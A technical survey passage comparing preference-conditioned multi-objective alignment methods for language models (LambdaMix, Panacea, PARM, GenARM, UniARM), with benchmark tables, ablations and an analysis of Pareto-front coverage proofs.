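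The disadvantage of standardising rewards is that λ no longer weights fixed quantities, because the size of a standardised reward depends on the other responses in its group. Karouzos and Aletras point out that training therefore need not maximise any fixed weighted sum of the original rewards. The argument that a maximiser of J_λ lies on the Pareto front then doesn't directly apply.

### Three tasks and four models

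Karouzos and Aletras tested LambdaMix on three pairs of objectives:

- **Safety:** answer prompts helpfully while avoiding harmful content. Learned reward models score both goals.
- **Maths:** solve school-level problems while obeying two instructions about format, length or wording, such as using no commas.
- **Rewriting:** rewrite an online comment to hide a personal attribute, such as the writer's age or job, while keeping the original wording as far as possible. Another language model judges whether the rewrite still reveals the attribute.

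The experiments used three Qwen models and Olmo 3 7B, with each method tested at 11 weightings. Only the two largest models were tested on the rewriting task. The baselines included HoE, which routes between separately trained adapters. Hypervolumes in the table can be compared within a row, but not between tasks.

| Task and model | LambdaMix | LambdaMix without step 5 | Weights in the prompt | Panacea | Adapters averaged afterwards | HoE | Untrained model |
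|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, Qwen3-4B | 0.791 | 0.768 | 0.747 | 0.633 | 0.737 | 0.758 | 0.620 |
| Safety, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.874 | 0.848 | 0.776 | 0.691 | 0.743 | 0.760 | 0.685 |
| Safety, Qwen3.6-27B | 0.855 | 0.827 | 0.796 | 0.707 | 0.748 | 0.766 | 0.697 |
| Safety, Olmo 3 7B | 0.763 | 0.703 | 0.440 | 0.373 | 0.624 | 0.784 | 0.367 |
| Maths, Qwen3-4B | 0.656 | 0.737 | 0.534 | 0.542 | 0.593 | 0.581 | 0.490 |
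| Maths, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.810 | 0.759 | 0.522 | 0.483 | 0.685 | 0.686 | 0.466 |
| Maths, Qwen3.6-27B | 0.890 | 0.898 | 0.572 | 0.497 | 0.796 | 0.823 | 0.479 |
| Maths, Olmo 3 7B | 0.529 | 0.514 | 0.404 | 0.155 | 0.414 | 0.558 | 0.117 |
| Rewriting, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.386 | 0.438 | 0.332 | 0.395 | 0.419 | 0.429 | 0.342 |
| Rewriting, Qwen3.6-27B | 0.446 | 0.455 | 0.353 | 0.368 | 0.360 | 0.368 | 0.341 |

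LambdaMix did best on the safety task with Qwen3.5-9B. Across weightings, its helpfulness scores spanned 1.931 points and its harmlessness scores 1.982, compared with 0.300 and 0.379 when the preference weights were in the prompt. At λ = (0.4, 0.6), LambdaMix scored 5.501 for helpfulness and 8.622 for harmlessness, each higher than any baseline scored on that objective at any weighting, so the wider range didn't come from lower quality.

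Control was weaker on Qwen3-4B, with spans of 0.787 and 0.319, and harmlessness fell in three of the ten steps that raised its weight. Prompting became more effective with model size. Its harmlessness span grew from 0.379 on the 9-billion-parameter model to 1.205 on the 27-billion-parameter one. Wang and colleagues saw a similar trend in much smaller models when they tested CLP. LambdaMix still had a wider span on the 27-billion-parameter model, 1.684, but its lead over prompting may keep shrinking as models grow.

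As λ's weight on accuracy rose from 0 to 1, Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy on the maths task rose from 47% to 95% and its compliance with the instructions fell from 98% to 75%, with no reversals. These figures probably overstate how much mathematical ability changes. An answer counts as correct only if the number appears between special tags, so some of the lost accuracy may be due to missing tags. Instructions such as "use at most 40 words" also leave little room for working.

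The rewriting results are harder to interpret because the test used only 111 comments. Without step 5, LambdaMix's score for hiding attributes on Qwen3.5-9B spanned a range of 0.117, equivalent to 13 comments. The models also changed the comments very little. At one setting on Qwen3.6-27B, the rewrites had a word-overlap score of 0.94 with the originals, and the judge still found evidence of the attribute in 54% of them. Training used the same judge as the test, so the successes might partly reflect quirks specific to that judge.

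### Why λ has to set both the mixture and the rewards

In LambdaMix, λ determines both which model generates the responses during training and which responses are rewarded. Karouzos and Aletras tested whether λ needs to vary in both roles by fixing it at (0.5, 0.5) in one or both during training, then varying the mixture as usual at test time.

As with CLP's copies, an adapter's share of each update equals its weight in the mixture, and each objective affects the update in proportion to its weight in the reward. An objective's influence on an adapter is therefore the average product of these two weights. If λ₁ is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the average of λ₁ × λ₁ is 1/3 and the average of λ₁ × λ₂ is 1/6, so an adapter's own objective should affect it twice as much as the other one does. If either the mixture weights or the reward weights are fixed at 0.5, both averages are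 1/4, so nothing should make the adapters differ.

The table shows these averages beside the measured results for Qwen3.5-9B on the safety task. The calculation assumes plain gradient steps and uniform sampling, so it explains the pattern but not the exact sizes.

| What λ sets in training | Influence of own objective | Influence of other objective | Hypervolume | Helpfulness span | Harmlessness span |
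|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture and rewards | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0.874 | 1.931 | 1.982 |
| Mixture only | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.814 | 0.116 | 0.108 |
| Rewards only | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.796 | 0.138 | 0.175 |
| Neither | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.820 | 0.117 | 0.169 |

Varying only the mixture or only the rewards was no better than varying neither. The pattern was the same on the other tasks. On maths, for example, the accuracy span was 0.287 for the full method, 0.050 when only the mixture varied and 0.017 when only the rewards did. This is the strongest evidence in the paper, because the four versions had the same architecture, starting values, data and training budget. It shows that steerability comes from matching each mixture to its own objective, and that having two adapters is not enough.

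The ablation also shows that nearly half of LambdaMix's hypervolume advantage over prompting on this task comes from something other than conditioning on λ. The version that varied neither scored 0.820, well above prompting's 0.776, although it was trained for only one balance.

One possible cause is that two rank-8 adapters have more capacity than one. Another is the starting values. LambdaMix draws the initial entries of each A from the range −0.354 to 0.354. The default range in PEFT, the adapter library that Karouzos and Aletras used, is about 23 times narrower for a layer with 4,096 inputs. With a larger A, the same change to B has a larger effect on the model, so if the baselines used the default, LambdaMix in effect learned faster than they did.

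The separately trained models look undertrained. With equal weights, LambdaMix scored 5.586 for helpfulness, higher than any baseline, including models trained for helpfulness alone. The results therefore show that LambdaMix learns more from 500 updates under these settings, but not that joint training would still score higher if every method trained until it stopped improving.

Karouzos and Aletras included only the version of CLP that puts the weights in the prompt. CLP's parameter mixing would have been a useful comparison, because it also trains separate parameters together under the same λ. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether small adapters lose any quality relative to CLP's larger copies.

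### Testing Panacea again

Panacea barely improved on the untrained model in the safety experiments. Its hypervolume was 0.6906 on Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 0.6850 before training, and the helpfulness span was only 0.156. Each objective had five reversals over the ten steps between weightings, about as many as expected if λ had no effect and the scores varied at random.

The training settings can explain most of this. Karouzos and Aletras used 500 updates with a learning rate that started at 0.000001 and decayed. Their optimiser, AdamW, typically moves a parameter by at most about the learning rate in each update, so a parameter could move by only roughly 0.00025 over the whole run. Panacea's scaling factor s and its shared diagonal entries start at zero, so they could hardly grow. The entries of U and V start at a typical size of 0.02 and could change by only about 1%, so the adapter's directions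 stayed close to their random starting values.

At the original learning rate of 0.002, one full-sized step could move s eight times as far as the entire run in the re-test. Several other settings differed too:

| Setting | Original Panacea | Re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier on the adapter | 64 | 16 |
| Strength of the KL penalty | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Layers adapted | all attention and feed-forward layers | some attention matrices |
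| Starting models | base models tuned on general instructions | recent Qwen models and Olmo 3 7B |

The multiplier for the re-test assumes that Panacea used the experiment's default scaling. Almost every change in the table makes it harder for λ to have an effect. The starting models also matter, since Zhong and colleagues had difficulty steering safety-trained models.

A re-implementation like this can show that a method doesn't work with settings chosen for another method, which is useful to know because a design that needs careful tuning takes more work to use. But it doesn't establish how well Panacea would work on these models with suitable settings, or that the original results were wrong.

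The re-test on Llama 2 by Lee and colleagues is more informative, because Panacea did learn there. Besides hypervolume, they recorded each method's weighted score at its worst weighting. For helpfulness and harmlessness, Panacea scored 0.315 and Rewarded Soups 0.293, but this difference is well within the variation between runs. For humour and helpfulness, Panacea scored clearly lower, at 0.196 against 0.349. Together with Panacea's lower hypervolumes, these results cast doubt on the large advantage originally reported for it, though the low learning rates may explain part of the gap.

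### When standardising the rewards helps

Standardising each reward separately raised LambdaMix's hypervolume on the safety task for all four models. On the maths task, it raised hypervolume for two models and lowered it for the other two, with a large drop for Qwen3-4B from 0.737 to 0.656. It also lowered hypervolume on the rewriting task for both models tested.

The safety scores come from two learned models with no natural common scale, so standardising them makes sense. The maths and rewriting scores already lie between 0 and 1, and standardising them can distort the balance between objectives by magnifying rare failures. If four of eight answers are wrong, each wrong answer gets a standardised score of −0.94. If only one is wrong, it gets −2.47. When the model fails an objective it nearly always meets, that failure can therefore have a strong effect on training, whatever weight the user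 gave the objective. Karouzos and Aletras suggest a similar explanation for the lower hypervolumes.

Standardisation has effects that hypervolume doesn't capture. On rewriting with Qwen3.6-27B, it removed all three reversals but made control coarser, because five of the 11 weightings then produced identical scores.

Including or omitting step 5 also affects how LambdaMix ranks against other methods. On rewriting with Qwen3.5-9B, the standard version had a lower hypervolume than HoE, averaging and even the barely trained Panacea, and only the version without step 5 had a higher hypervolume than all three. A developer would have to choose between the two versions before seeing the test results, so taking the better figure for each task somewhat overstates the method's performance.

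### Olmo, HoE and larger numbers of objectives

On Olmo 3 7B, HoE had a higher hypervolume than LambdaMix on both safety (0.784 against 0.763) and maths (0.558 against 0.529). Its spans were also wider. On safety, helpfulness varied by 6.11 points with HoE and 3.74 with LambdaMix. Training adapters separately and combining them well can therefore beat training them together, though HoE needed three training stages instead of one.

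The Olmo checkpoint was a base model, whereas the Qwen models had been chat-trained. That probably explains why λ had more effect on Olmo, where LambdaMix's helpfulness span was about twice as wide as on any Qwen model and there were no reversals. Starting from a base model may also have helped HoE, since two adapters can specialise further when the model doesn't already have a settled way of answering.

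However, the safety results for Olmo are not fully consistent. Averaging the two single-objective adapters gave a helpfulness span of 2.95 with no reversals, so the highest and lowest scores came from the corners, where all the weight is on one adapter. The five specialist models should include those same two adapters, but their span was only 0.53. HoE also builds on that pair, so its lead on safety needs checking. The maths results have no such mismatch.

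Karouzos and Aletras tested only pairs of objectives and left larger numbers to future work. The formula is easy to extend, but the adapters may specialise less as objectives are added. By the calculation used for the ablation, an adapter's own objective has 2/(m + 1) of the total influence on it when there are m objectives and weightings are sampled uniformly. That share is two-thirds for two objectives and 18% for ten. Sampling weightings that put all the weight on one objective more often would raise the share, but would leave less training at intermediate weightings.

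On a robotics problem with seven tasks, PaLoRA learned faster than PaMaL and reached a higher hypervolume, even when both trained for five times as long as in the main experiment. Its rank-4 adapters increased a small network's parameter count by 62%, whereas PaMaL needed seven full copies of the network. But the seven tasks all involve predicting the forces at a robot arm's joints from the same measurements, so they may conflict much less than goals such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

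## Can a small preference-conditioned model steer a larger frozen one?

The designs described so far train the language model that writes the answers, or at least an adapter or prefix inside it. Even training an adapter is too expensive for many researchers when the model has 65 billion parameters. *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, ICML 2025) leaves the large model frozen and puts the preference vector λ into a second model, which can be much smaller. The two models run together, and the second adjusts the large model's choice of each token.

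### A reward for every token

An ordinary reward model scores a finished response, which doesn't directly show which token should come next. One workaround is to score unfinished responses anyway, but the scores are unreliable because the reward model has only seen finished ones. Another is to write out a continuation for each candidate token and score those, which is slow. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, instead use an autoregressive reward model, a language model whose log-probabilities serve as rewards:

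r(x, y) = log π_r(y₁ | x) + log π_r(y₂ | x, y₁) + …

Each term is the reward for one token. Training uses pairs of responses and the loss

ℓ = −log σ( β_r [ log π_r(y⁺ | x) − log π_r(y⁻ | x) ] )

which is the DPO loss without the comparison to a starting model. With a 7-billion-parameter language model and a reward model of the same size, GenARM took 7.28 seconds to generate 128 tokens. A method that writes out continuations took 130.53 seconds.

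Xu and colleagues prove that requiring rewards to be log-probabilities loses no generality. Subtracting a suitable constant for each prompt turns any reward function into a log-probability and, as in Panacea's RLHF training, doesn't change the optimal model.

### Combining the two models

PARM multiplies the two models' probabilities for each candidate token:

p(token) ∝ π_base(token) × π_λ(token)^(1/β)

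Here π_base is the frozen model, π_λ is the reward model at the user's weighting, and ∝ means the results are rescaled to sum to one. Both probabilities depend on the prompt and the text so far. A smaller β gives the reward model more influence.

Suppose the only candidates for the first word of an answer to a risky question are "Sure" and "Sorry". With β = 1 and helpfulness first in λ, the calculation might look like this:

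| | "Sure" | "Sorry" |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Reward model at λ = (0.8, 0.2) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Combined | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Reward model at λ = (0.2, 0.8) | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Combined | 0.21 | 0.79 |

In the last row, the products are 0.07 and 0.27, and dividing by their sum gives 0.21 and 0.79. Raising β to 2 would weaken the reward model's influence and bring "Sure" back up to 0.44.

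The formula comes from the optimal solution to J_λ for whole responses. Applying it one token at a time is an approximation, because the rescaling factor at each step depends on the tokens already chosen. The sampled text therefore isn't guaranteed to follow the optimal distribution.

GenARM trains one reward model for each objective and multiplies the frozen model's probability by each reward model's probability raised to the power λᵢ/β. Lin and colleagues object that every reward model must run at every token, and that separately trained reward models may conflict when combined. The second objection can only concern errors in the learned rewards, because with exact rewards GenARM's combination would already match J_λ, which sums them in the same proportions.

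PARM trains a single reward model for all weightings. As in COS-DPO, each training step draws a λ and minimises the λ-weighted sum of the objectives' losses, and training does not use text generated by the finished system. The frozen model is not used in training, so the same reward model can later guide a different frozen model.

This loss treats trade-offs somewhat differently from a weighted sum of rewards, because its labels record which response is better on each objective but not by how much. Suppose one response is more helpful and the other is more harmless. At λ = (0.8, 0.2), the loss on that pair is lowest when the reward model gives the helpful response a 0.8 probability of being preferred. At an even weighting, the loss is lowest when that probability is 0.5, even if the helpful response is only slightly more helpful and far more dangerous.

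### The PBLoRA adapter

The reward model takes λ through preference-aware bilinear low-rank adaptation, or PBLoRA. It places a small square matrix between the two thin matrices of an ordinary low-rank adapter:

W(λ) = W₀ + s · B C(λ) A

C is r by r, where r is the adapter's rank, and s is a fixed scaling factor. (Lin and colleagues call the small matrix W, but C avoids confusion with the full weight matrix.) They divide the update into a part that every user shares and a part that depends on λ:

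B C(λ) A = B₁C₁A₁ + B₂C₂(λ)A₂

A single linear layer generates C₂ from λ. With m objectives, this amounts to mixing m trained matrices:

C₂(λ) = λ₁M₁ + … + λ_mM_m

In the main experiments, both parts have rank 4, so C₂ has 16 entries. The adapter covers three attention matrices in each layer, or 96 matrices in a model with the dimensions of Llama-7B, so changing λ updates 1,536 numbers. With two objectives, M₁ and M₂ account for 3,072 of the adapter's roughly 6.3 million trainable parameters. GenARM needs a separate adapter of about this size for every objective.

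Lin and colleagues argue that PBLoRA is more expressive than ordinary LoRA. Write b₁ to b_r for the columns of B and a₁ to a_r for the rows of A, treated as column vectors. Ordinary LoRA pairs each column with one row:

BA = b₁a₁ᵀ + b₂a₂ᵀ + … + b_ra_rᵀ

With C in the middle, every column of B can combine with every row of A, and the entry c_ij sets the strength of b_ia_jᵀ. For example, c₁₂ determines how much the input along a₂ affects the output along b₁. If B and A have full rank r, these r² products are linearly independent. If a combination of them is zero, the sum of c_ija_j over j must be zero for each i because the b's are independent, and every c_ij must then be zero because the a's are independent. The update can therefore vary in r² dimensions (16 at r = 4), compared with r if only the diagonal entries can change, as in Panacea.

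But this advantage exists only while B and A stay fixed and C changes. For any single weighting, BCA equals (BC)A, an ordinary low-rank adapter of the same rank. The user also can't move C₂ freely in all 16 dimensions, because with two objectives it is always a mixture of M₁ and M₂, and changing λ moves it along a straight line.

The proof also doesn't address how well the adapter trains. *Mixture-of-Subspaces in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2024) is somewhat encouraging because it consistently improved LoRA's results by adding a trainable mixing matrix. Ordinary LoRA could absorb that matrix into B, so the benefit probably comes from easier training rather than greater expressiveness.

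An ablation in the PARM paper also supports this. On the safety task below, the reward model reached a hypervolume of 101.81 with Panacea's adapter, 104.42 with an 8 by 8 matrix that depended entirely on λ, and 113.38 with the default split. The default did better than the 8 by 8 version despite having 32 dimensions instead of 64. Most of the improvement came from reserving some capacity for all users. The experiment placed Panacea's adapter in the reward model, so it doesn't test Panacea itself, which trains the model that answers.

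### Safety and assistant experiments

For the safety task, Lin and colleagues used 8,000 training examples from PKU-SafeRLHF-10K, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. The reward models started from Alpaca-7B and guided either a frozen Alpaca-7B or a frozen Alpaca-65B. Two public reward models scored the answers at 11 weightings.

The assistant task added humour as a third objective and used 36 weightings. Its reward models started from TinyLLaMA-1.1B-Chat and guided LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. Another baseline, MOD, trains one language model per objective and combines their token scores using λ. When the frozen model was larger, a variant of MOD used small trained models to guide it.

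Each cell gives the hypervolume, then the weighted score, which the paper calls the mean inner product. Results are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Safety, 7B guiding 7B | Safety, 7B guiding 65B | Assistant, 1.1B guiding 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 69.79 / 1.40 | not tested | not tested |
| MOD or its variant | 89.96 / 2.15 | 96.57 / 2.94 | 42.92 / 0.92 |
| GenARM | 99.34 / 0.80 | 114.76 / 1.81 | 44.38 / 0.93 |
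| PARM | 113.38 / 2.59 | 121.73 / 3.46 | 82.12 / 1.42 |

PARM did best in every column. Its hypervolume exceeded GenARM's by 14% and 6% on safety and by 85% on the assistant task. In the first column, GenARM had the second-highest hypervolume but the lowest weighted score. This can happen when a method produces good trade-offs but doesn't match them to the requested preference weightings.

One example prompt is a request for ways to commit insurance fraud without getting caught. PARM's answer listed methods when all the weight was on helpfulness and was a refusal when all the weight was on harmlessness. At an even weighting, the answer recommended filing accurate claims with valid documents and seeking legal advice.

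The safety comparison may have favoured PARM in two ways. PARM was trained for two passes through the data, and GenARM for only one. The exponent on GenARM's harmlessness model also could not exceed 1 in this comparison, whereas Xu and colleagues let it rise to 5 in their own experiments. The narrower range could have made GenARM's results cluster together, which is one of the faults Lin and colleagues found.

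The 65-billion-parameter result shows that a small reward model can shift a much larger model's answers without training the larger one. It doesn't show how well this works compared with training the large model directly, because the comparison includes neither a trained 65B model nor an unguided one. Xu and colleagues provide some evidence on this for a single general preference. Guiding a 7B model with their 7B reward model worked better than training it directly with DPO, and guiding a 13B model worked nearly as well as training it. For a 70B model, guidance recovered more than 70% of DPO's improvement. Guidance from a small model may therefore fall further behind direct training as the large model grows.

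### Conflicting reruns

Two later groups repeated the safety comparison. *UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) used nearly the same settings and got similar hypervolumes (108.95 for PARM and 97.68 for GenARM). But GenARM's weighted score was 1.78 instead of the original 0.80, so PARM's lead on that measure shrank from 224% to 54%.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, found the opposite, with GenARM ahead of PARM. With Alpaca-7B, PARM had a hypervolume of 102.64, compared with 110.66 for GenARM and 114.05 for MOD. With Alpaca-65B, PARM scored 221.96 and GenARM 262.23. They always chose the most probable token instead of sampling, and their plotted weightings put between 10% and 80% of the weight on helpfulness, which leaves out the extremes. They were also promoting a rival method, so they had little reason to tune PARM carefully.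 Even so, the result suggests that PARM's advantage over GenARM depends on the settings.

Chen and colleagues' method, CAGE, treats each objective as a party that offers the frozen model incentives to choose particular tokens, and calculates a balance between the offers. In one version, they used a single reward model with PARM's architecture but combined its outputs by this rule, and hypervolume rose from 102.64 to 176.60. The rule for combining the models may therefore matter more than the small differences between reward models.

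### UniARM's redesign

Xie and colleagues argue that PBLoRA poorly separates its shared and preference-specific parts. The shared part can learn features that serve only one objective, and the preference-specific part may miss what distinguishes each objective. They call this feature entanglement and say it causes PARM's uneven response to λ.

On a prompt asking how to vandalise a classroom, reducing the weight on helpfulness from 0.6 to 0.5 raised PARM's helpfulness score from 3.75 to 11.13. At 0.4, the score fell to −3.64. UniARM's score changed more smoothly over the same range, from 2.65 to 1.64 to 0.78. Over all 11 weightings, though, both systems had two reversals in helpfulness on this prompt. On the paper's other example, PARM had four and UniARM had two. Two prompts can't establish a general difference between the systems, and uneven scores don't show that entanglement is the cause.

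UniARM keeps a shared low-rank update but removes the separate preference-specific one. Instead, λ rescales and shifts the features that the shared part produces, as in the FiLM approach behind NP-DPO. For an input h to one adapted matrix, the calculation is:

1. Compute the shared features: h′ = (W₀ + B₁C₁A₁)h.
2. Turn a short description of each objective, such as "The response should be cheerful and amusing", into a vector, and average these vectors using λ to get o.
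3. Use o to generate a scale and a shift: γ = B₂C_γA₂o and η = B₂C_ηA₂o.
4. Output (1 + γ) ⊙ h′ + η.

λ can change a matrix's output along only four directions in PBLoRA, whereas in UniARM it can strengthen or weaken every output feature, although a rank-4 calculation still determines the pattern of changes. Both designs have about the same number of trainable parameters. Once λ is known, an operator can merge UniARM's scale and shift into the reward model's weights and biases, so UniARM runs no slower than PARM.

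Xie and colleagues also added a second term to the training loss. For each pair, they weight the reward scores by λ and train the model to prefer the response with the higher total. Unlike the separate labels, this takes account of how much better a response is on each objective. An ablation on the safety task separates the two changes:

| Reward model's adapter and training | Hypervolume | Weighted score |
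|---|---|---|
| PBLoRA, as in PARM | 108.95 | 2.75 |
| New adapter without the shared update | 99.52 | 2.20 |
| New adapter | 123.53 | 3.23 |
| New adapter and extra loss term | 129.16 | 3.58 |

The adapter accounts for about 70% of the gain in hypervolume. This supports the redesign, but not necessarily the entanglement explanation. The benefit of the extra term is harder to interpret because its labels come from the same kind of reward-model scores that the test uses.

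With a 65-billion-parameter frozen model, UniARM reached a hypervolume of 131.81 and PARM reached 120.85. UniARM's hypervolume rose by only 2% when the frozen model grew from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, so its scores on this task seem to depend mainly on the small model. The tests don't measure whether the larger model keeps its knowledge and accuracy when the small model guides it.

The same question arises in the assistant task, where reward models based on Tulu-2-7B guided Tulu-2-13B. UniARM's hypervolume was 125.62, compared with 119.16 for PARM and 97.37 for GenARM. But β was 0.1, which raises the reward model's probabilities to the tenth power. In the first "Sure" or "Sorry" example, that would increase the probability of "Sure" from 78% to over 99%.

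### Running a second model at every token

Designs such as Panacea and LambdaMix can merge the user's adapter into the language model and then run that model alone. PARM and UniARM can merge the adapter only into the reward model, which still has to process every token alongside the frozen language model.

On the assistant task, PARM took 38.96 seconds to generate 512 tokens with one reward model, and GenARM took 48.39 seconds with three. PARM saved only about 19% of the time because the frozen 7-billion-parameter model has to run in either case. If the running times add up, each small reward model takes about 4.7 seconds and the frozen model about 34, so generation with PARM is roughly 14% slower than with the frozen model alone.

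That estimate is rough, since neither paper timed the frozen model alone. Using the Tulu models, Xie and colleagues measured 8.69 seconds to generate 128 tokens with PARM and 18.61 seconds with GenARM. By the same arithmetic, the 7B reward model would be slower than the 13B model it guides, so something besides model size must have affected the times.

The reward model also takes up memory. A 7-billion-parameter reward model adds about 11% more parameters to a 65B system, but 54% more to a 13B one. The two models need the same vocabulary, because the formula multiplies their probabilities token by token. The operator also needs the frozen model's probabilities for the candidate tokens, so the method won't work with a commercial service that returns only finished text.

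## Can one model cover the whole Pareto front?

All of these designs accept any weighting of the objectives. To cover the Pareto front, a model must produce a trade-off that no other dominates for each weighting, and the weightings together must reach every such trade-off. A model can fall short because it lacks capacity or training, but a model of any size can also fall short because of the rule that combines the objectives.

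### What a weighted sum can find

Suppose a developer can choose between only three policies, where a policy is a rule that sets the probability of each response to each prompt. Their average scores for helpfulness and harmlessness are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). None dominates another, so all three lie on the front. Their weighted sums are λ₁, λ₂ and 0.4. Because the weights sum to 1, at least one of them is always 0.5 or more, so no weighting selects the third policy, even though it is the only compromise.

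Tchebycheff scalarisation can select the compromise policy because it minimises the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal score, here (1, 1). At equal weights, each extreme policy falls short by 1 on one objective, so its largest weighted shortfall is 0.5. The compromise falls short by 0.6 on both, so its largest weighted shortfall is 0.3. The compromise remains the best choice for any λ₁ between 0.375 and 0.625.

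Missing the compromise matters less for language models because they sample their responses. A model that follows the (1, 0) policy half the time and the (0, 1) policy the other half scores (0.5, 0.5) on average, which dominates (0.4, 0.4). When random mixtures are possible, the front is the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

But a weighted sum doesn't let the user choose a point between the ends of this line. If a model follows the helpful policy with probability p, its weighted sum is λ₁p + λ₂(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1 if λ₁ is larger and at p = 0 if λ₂ is larger. For example, λ₁ = 0.51 gives (1, 0) and λ₁ = 0.49 gives (0, 1). At exactly equal weights, every p gives the same sum, so all the points on the line are equally optimal.

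A KL penalty smooths this jump. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, with rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the starting model is equally likely to give either. The best policy under the penalty gives the helpful response with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(λ₁ − λ₂)/β))

The table shows p under each rule, with β = 0.5 for the penalty.

| λ₁ | Weighted sum | Weighted sum with KL penalty | Tchebycheff |
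|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | any value | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 1 |

The penalty also narrows the range, so even a user who puts all the weight on helpfulness gets the other response 12% of the time. Lowering β to 0.1 almost removes that limit but brings back much of the jump, since p then rises from 0.02 to 0.98 as λ₁ goes from 0.3 to 0.7. The strength of the penalty therefore affects steerability as well as reward hacking.

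Averaging scores over many prompts also smooths the results of real models. Refusing reduces helpfulness more on some prompts than on others, so the best response changes at different values of λ for different prompts, and the average score changes gradually. It may still change unevenly. Lee and colleagues cite a 1997 result by Das and Dennis that evenly spaced weights in a weighted sum can produce very unevenly spaced points on the front.

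### Panacea's theorem

Zhong and colleagues prove that Panacea recovers the entire Pareto front, with linear or Tchebycheff scalarisation, under two assumptions:

- **Optimality:** for every preference vector, Panacea can maximise the corresponding combined objective.
- **Full expressiveness:** at any given preference vector, Panacea can represent every possible probability distribution over responses.

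For linear scalarisation, the proof goes as follows:

1. Take any two policies and choose between them at random each time. By the expressiveness assumption, Panacea can represent the resulting mixture as a single policy.
2. The mixture's scores lie on the straight line between the scores of the two policies. The set of achievable scores is therefore convex, which means it has no dents like the one that hid (0.4, 0.4).
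3. At any point on the front of a convex set, one can place a flat surface that touches the set without cutting into it. The tilt of that surface gives a λ for which the point has the highest weighted sum.
4. Training maximises the average of the combined objective over all weightings. If the model were below its best over some range of weightings, the average could still rise, so training would not be complete.

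The optimality assumption contains most of the conclusion. Step 4 requires a single set of trained parameters to be optimal for all weightings at once, which is much stronger than requiring each weighting to have some parameters that suit it. In the two-parameter example from Bone Soups, each weighting has its own best point, but averaging any one pair of endpoints can't reach all of them. The theorem shows that a weighted sum would cover the whole Pareto front if the model were optimal for every weighting, but not that one direction per objective in each weight matrix is enough to make the model optimal.

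The assumption about expressiveness can't literally hold, although Zhong and colleagues describe both assumptions as easy to satisfy and defend this one by pointing to the strong representational ability of language models. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion two-token responses, and an arbitrary distribution needs a separate probability for each, but the adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model has only about 25 million trained parameters. A model might come close enough on the responses that matter, but the theorem gives no estimate of how much worse the result would be with an approximation.

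### Checking the proof

The following checks are independent calculations, not results from the Panacea paper. In step 2, Zhong and colleagues calculate the mixture's score as the average of the two policies' scores. This is correct for expected rewards, but their objectives also contain logarithms of probabilities, and the logarithm of an average is not the average of the logarithms.

In supervised fine-tuning, the difference is harmless. Because the logarithm is concave, a mixture of two policies scores at least as well as their average. For example, if the policies give a response probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their average log-probability is −1.20, while an even mixture gives it a probability of 0.5 and a log-probability of −0.69. The same is true for reward with a KL penalty, since a mixture's penalty is never higher than the average of the two penalties. Step 2 becomes an inequality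 instead of an equality, which is enough for step 3 because a policy that does better than the straight line on every objective also fills the dent.

For DPO, the inequality can be reversed. If β = 1 and the starting model gives both responses in a pair equal probability, the score for the pair is log(p⁺ / (p⁺ + p⁻)), where p⁺ and p⁻ are the trained model's probabilities for the preferred and rejected responses.

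| Policy | p⁺ | p⁻ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.69 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.7 | −2.08 |
| Average of the two scores | | | −1.39 |
| Even mixture of A and B | 0.1 | 0.4 | −1.61 |

The mixture scores below the average, so the DPO objective is not concave in the policy and the published argument fails. Combining the policies differently, by averaging their log-probabilities for each response and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one, fixes the argument. DPO depends only on the difference between two log-probabilities, so the rescaling cancels out. Because log σ is concave in that difference, the new policy scores at least the average, and in the example it scores higher, at −1.29. The theorem's conclusion therefore still holds for DPO under the same assumptions.

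Step 4 can also fail when several policies tie for best. Without a KL penalty, a model that met both assumptions in the two-response example could return (1, 0) whenever λ₁ is above 0.5 and (0, 1) whenever it is below. It would be optimal at every weighting but miss almost the whole front. A KL penalty, which Panacea's RLHF objective includes, prevents this by making the best policy for each weighting unique.

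Tchebycheff scalarisation also needs a rule for ties. The paper relies on a lemma that a solution is Pareto optimal if and only if it is optimal for some weighting. But with an ideal score of (1, 1) and equal weights of 0.5, policies scoring (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.8) tie because both have a largest weighted shortfall of 0.25. A model could return the (0.5, 0.5) policy even though the other dominates it.

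### When combining separate models is enough

If separately trained models could be combined afterwards, covering the front would not require joint training. Wang and colleagues analyse this possibility for logit mixing, which averages the log-probabilities of two single-objective models with λ as the weights. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy's log-probabilities are linear in the weighted reward (up to a constant), and so in λ. Averaging two optimal models therefore gives the optimal policy for any λ in between. In the two-response example, the endpoint models have log-odds of 2 and −2 for the helpful response. At λ₁ = 0.7, the average is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8, which gives the probability of 0.69 in the table.

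Real models are only approximately optimal. Wang and colleagues prove that if each endpoint is within ε of its best possible value, the mixture's loss is at most a constant times

(λ₁R₁₂^λ₂ + λ₂R₂₁^λ₁ + 1/p_min²) · ε

R₁₂ is the largest value of π₁/π₂ over all responses, R₂₁ is the largest value of π₂/π₁, and p_min is the smallest probability that either model gives to any response of interest. The bound is small if both models give reasonable probability to the same responses. It can be infinite if one model never gives a response that the other does.

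The bound is almost useless as a numerical guarantee for long texts. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the last term alone multiplies ε by 2²⁰⁰. Its useful part is the condition that the endpoint models should overlap.

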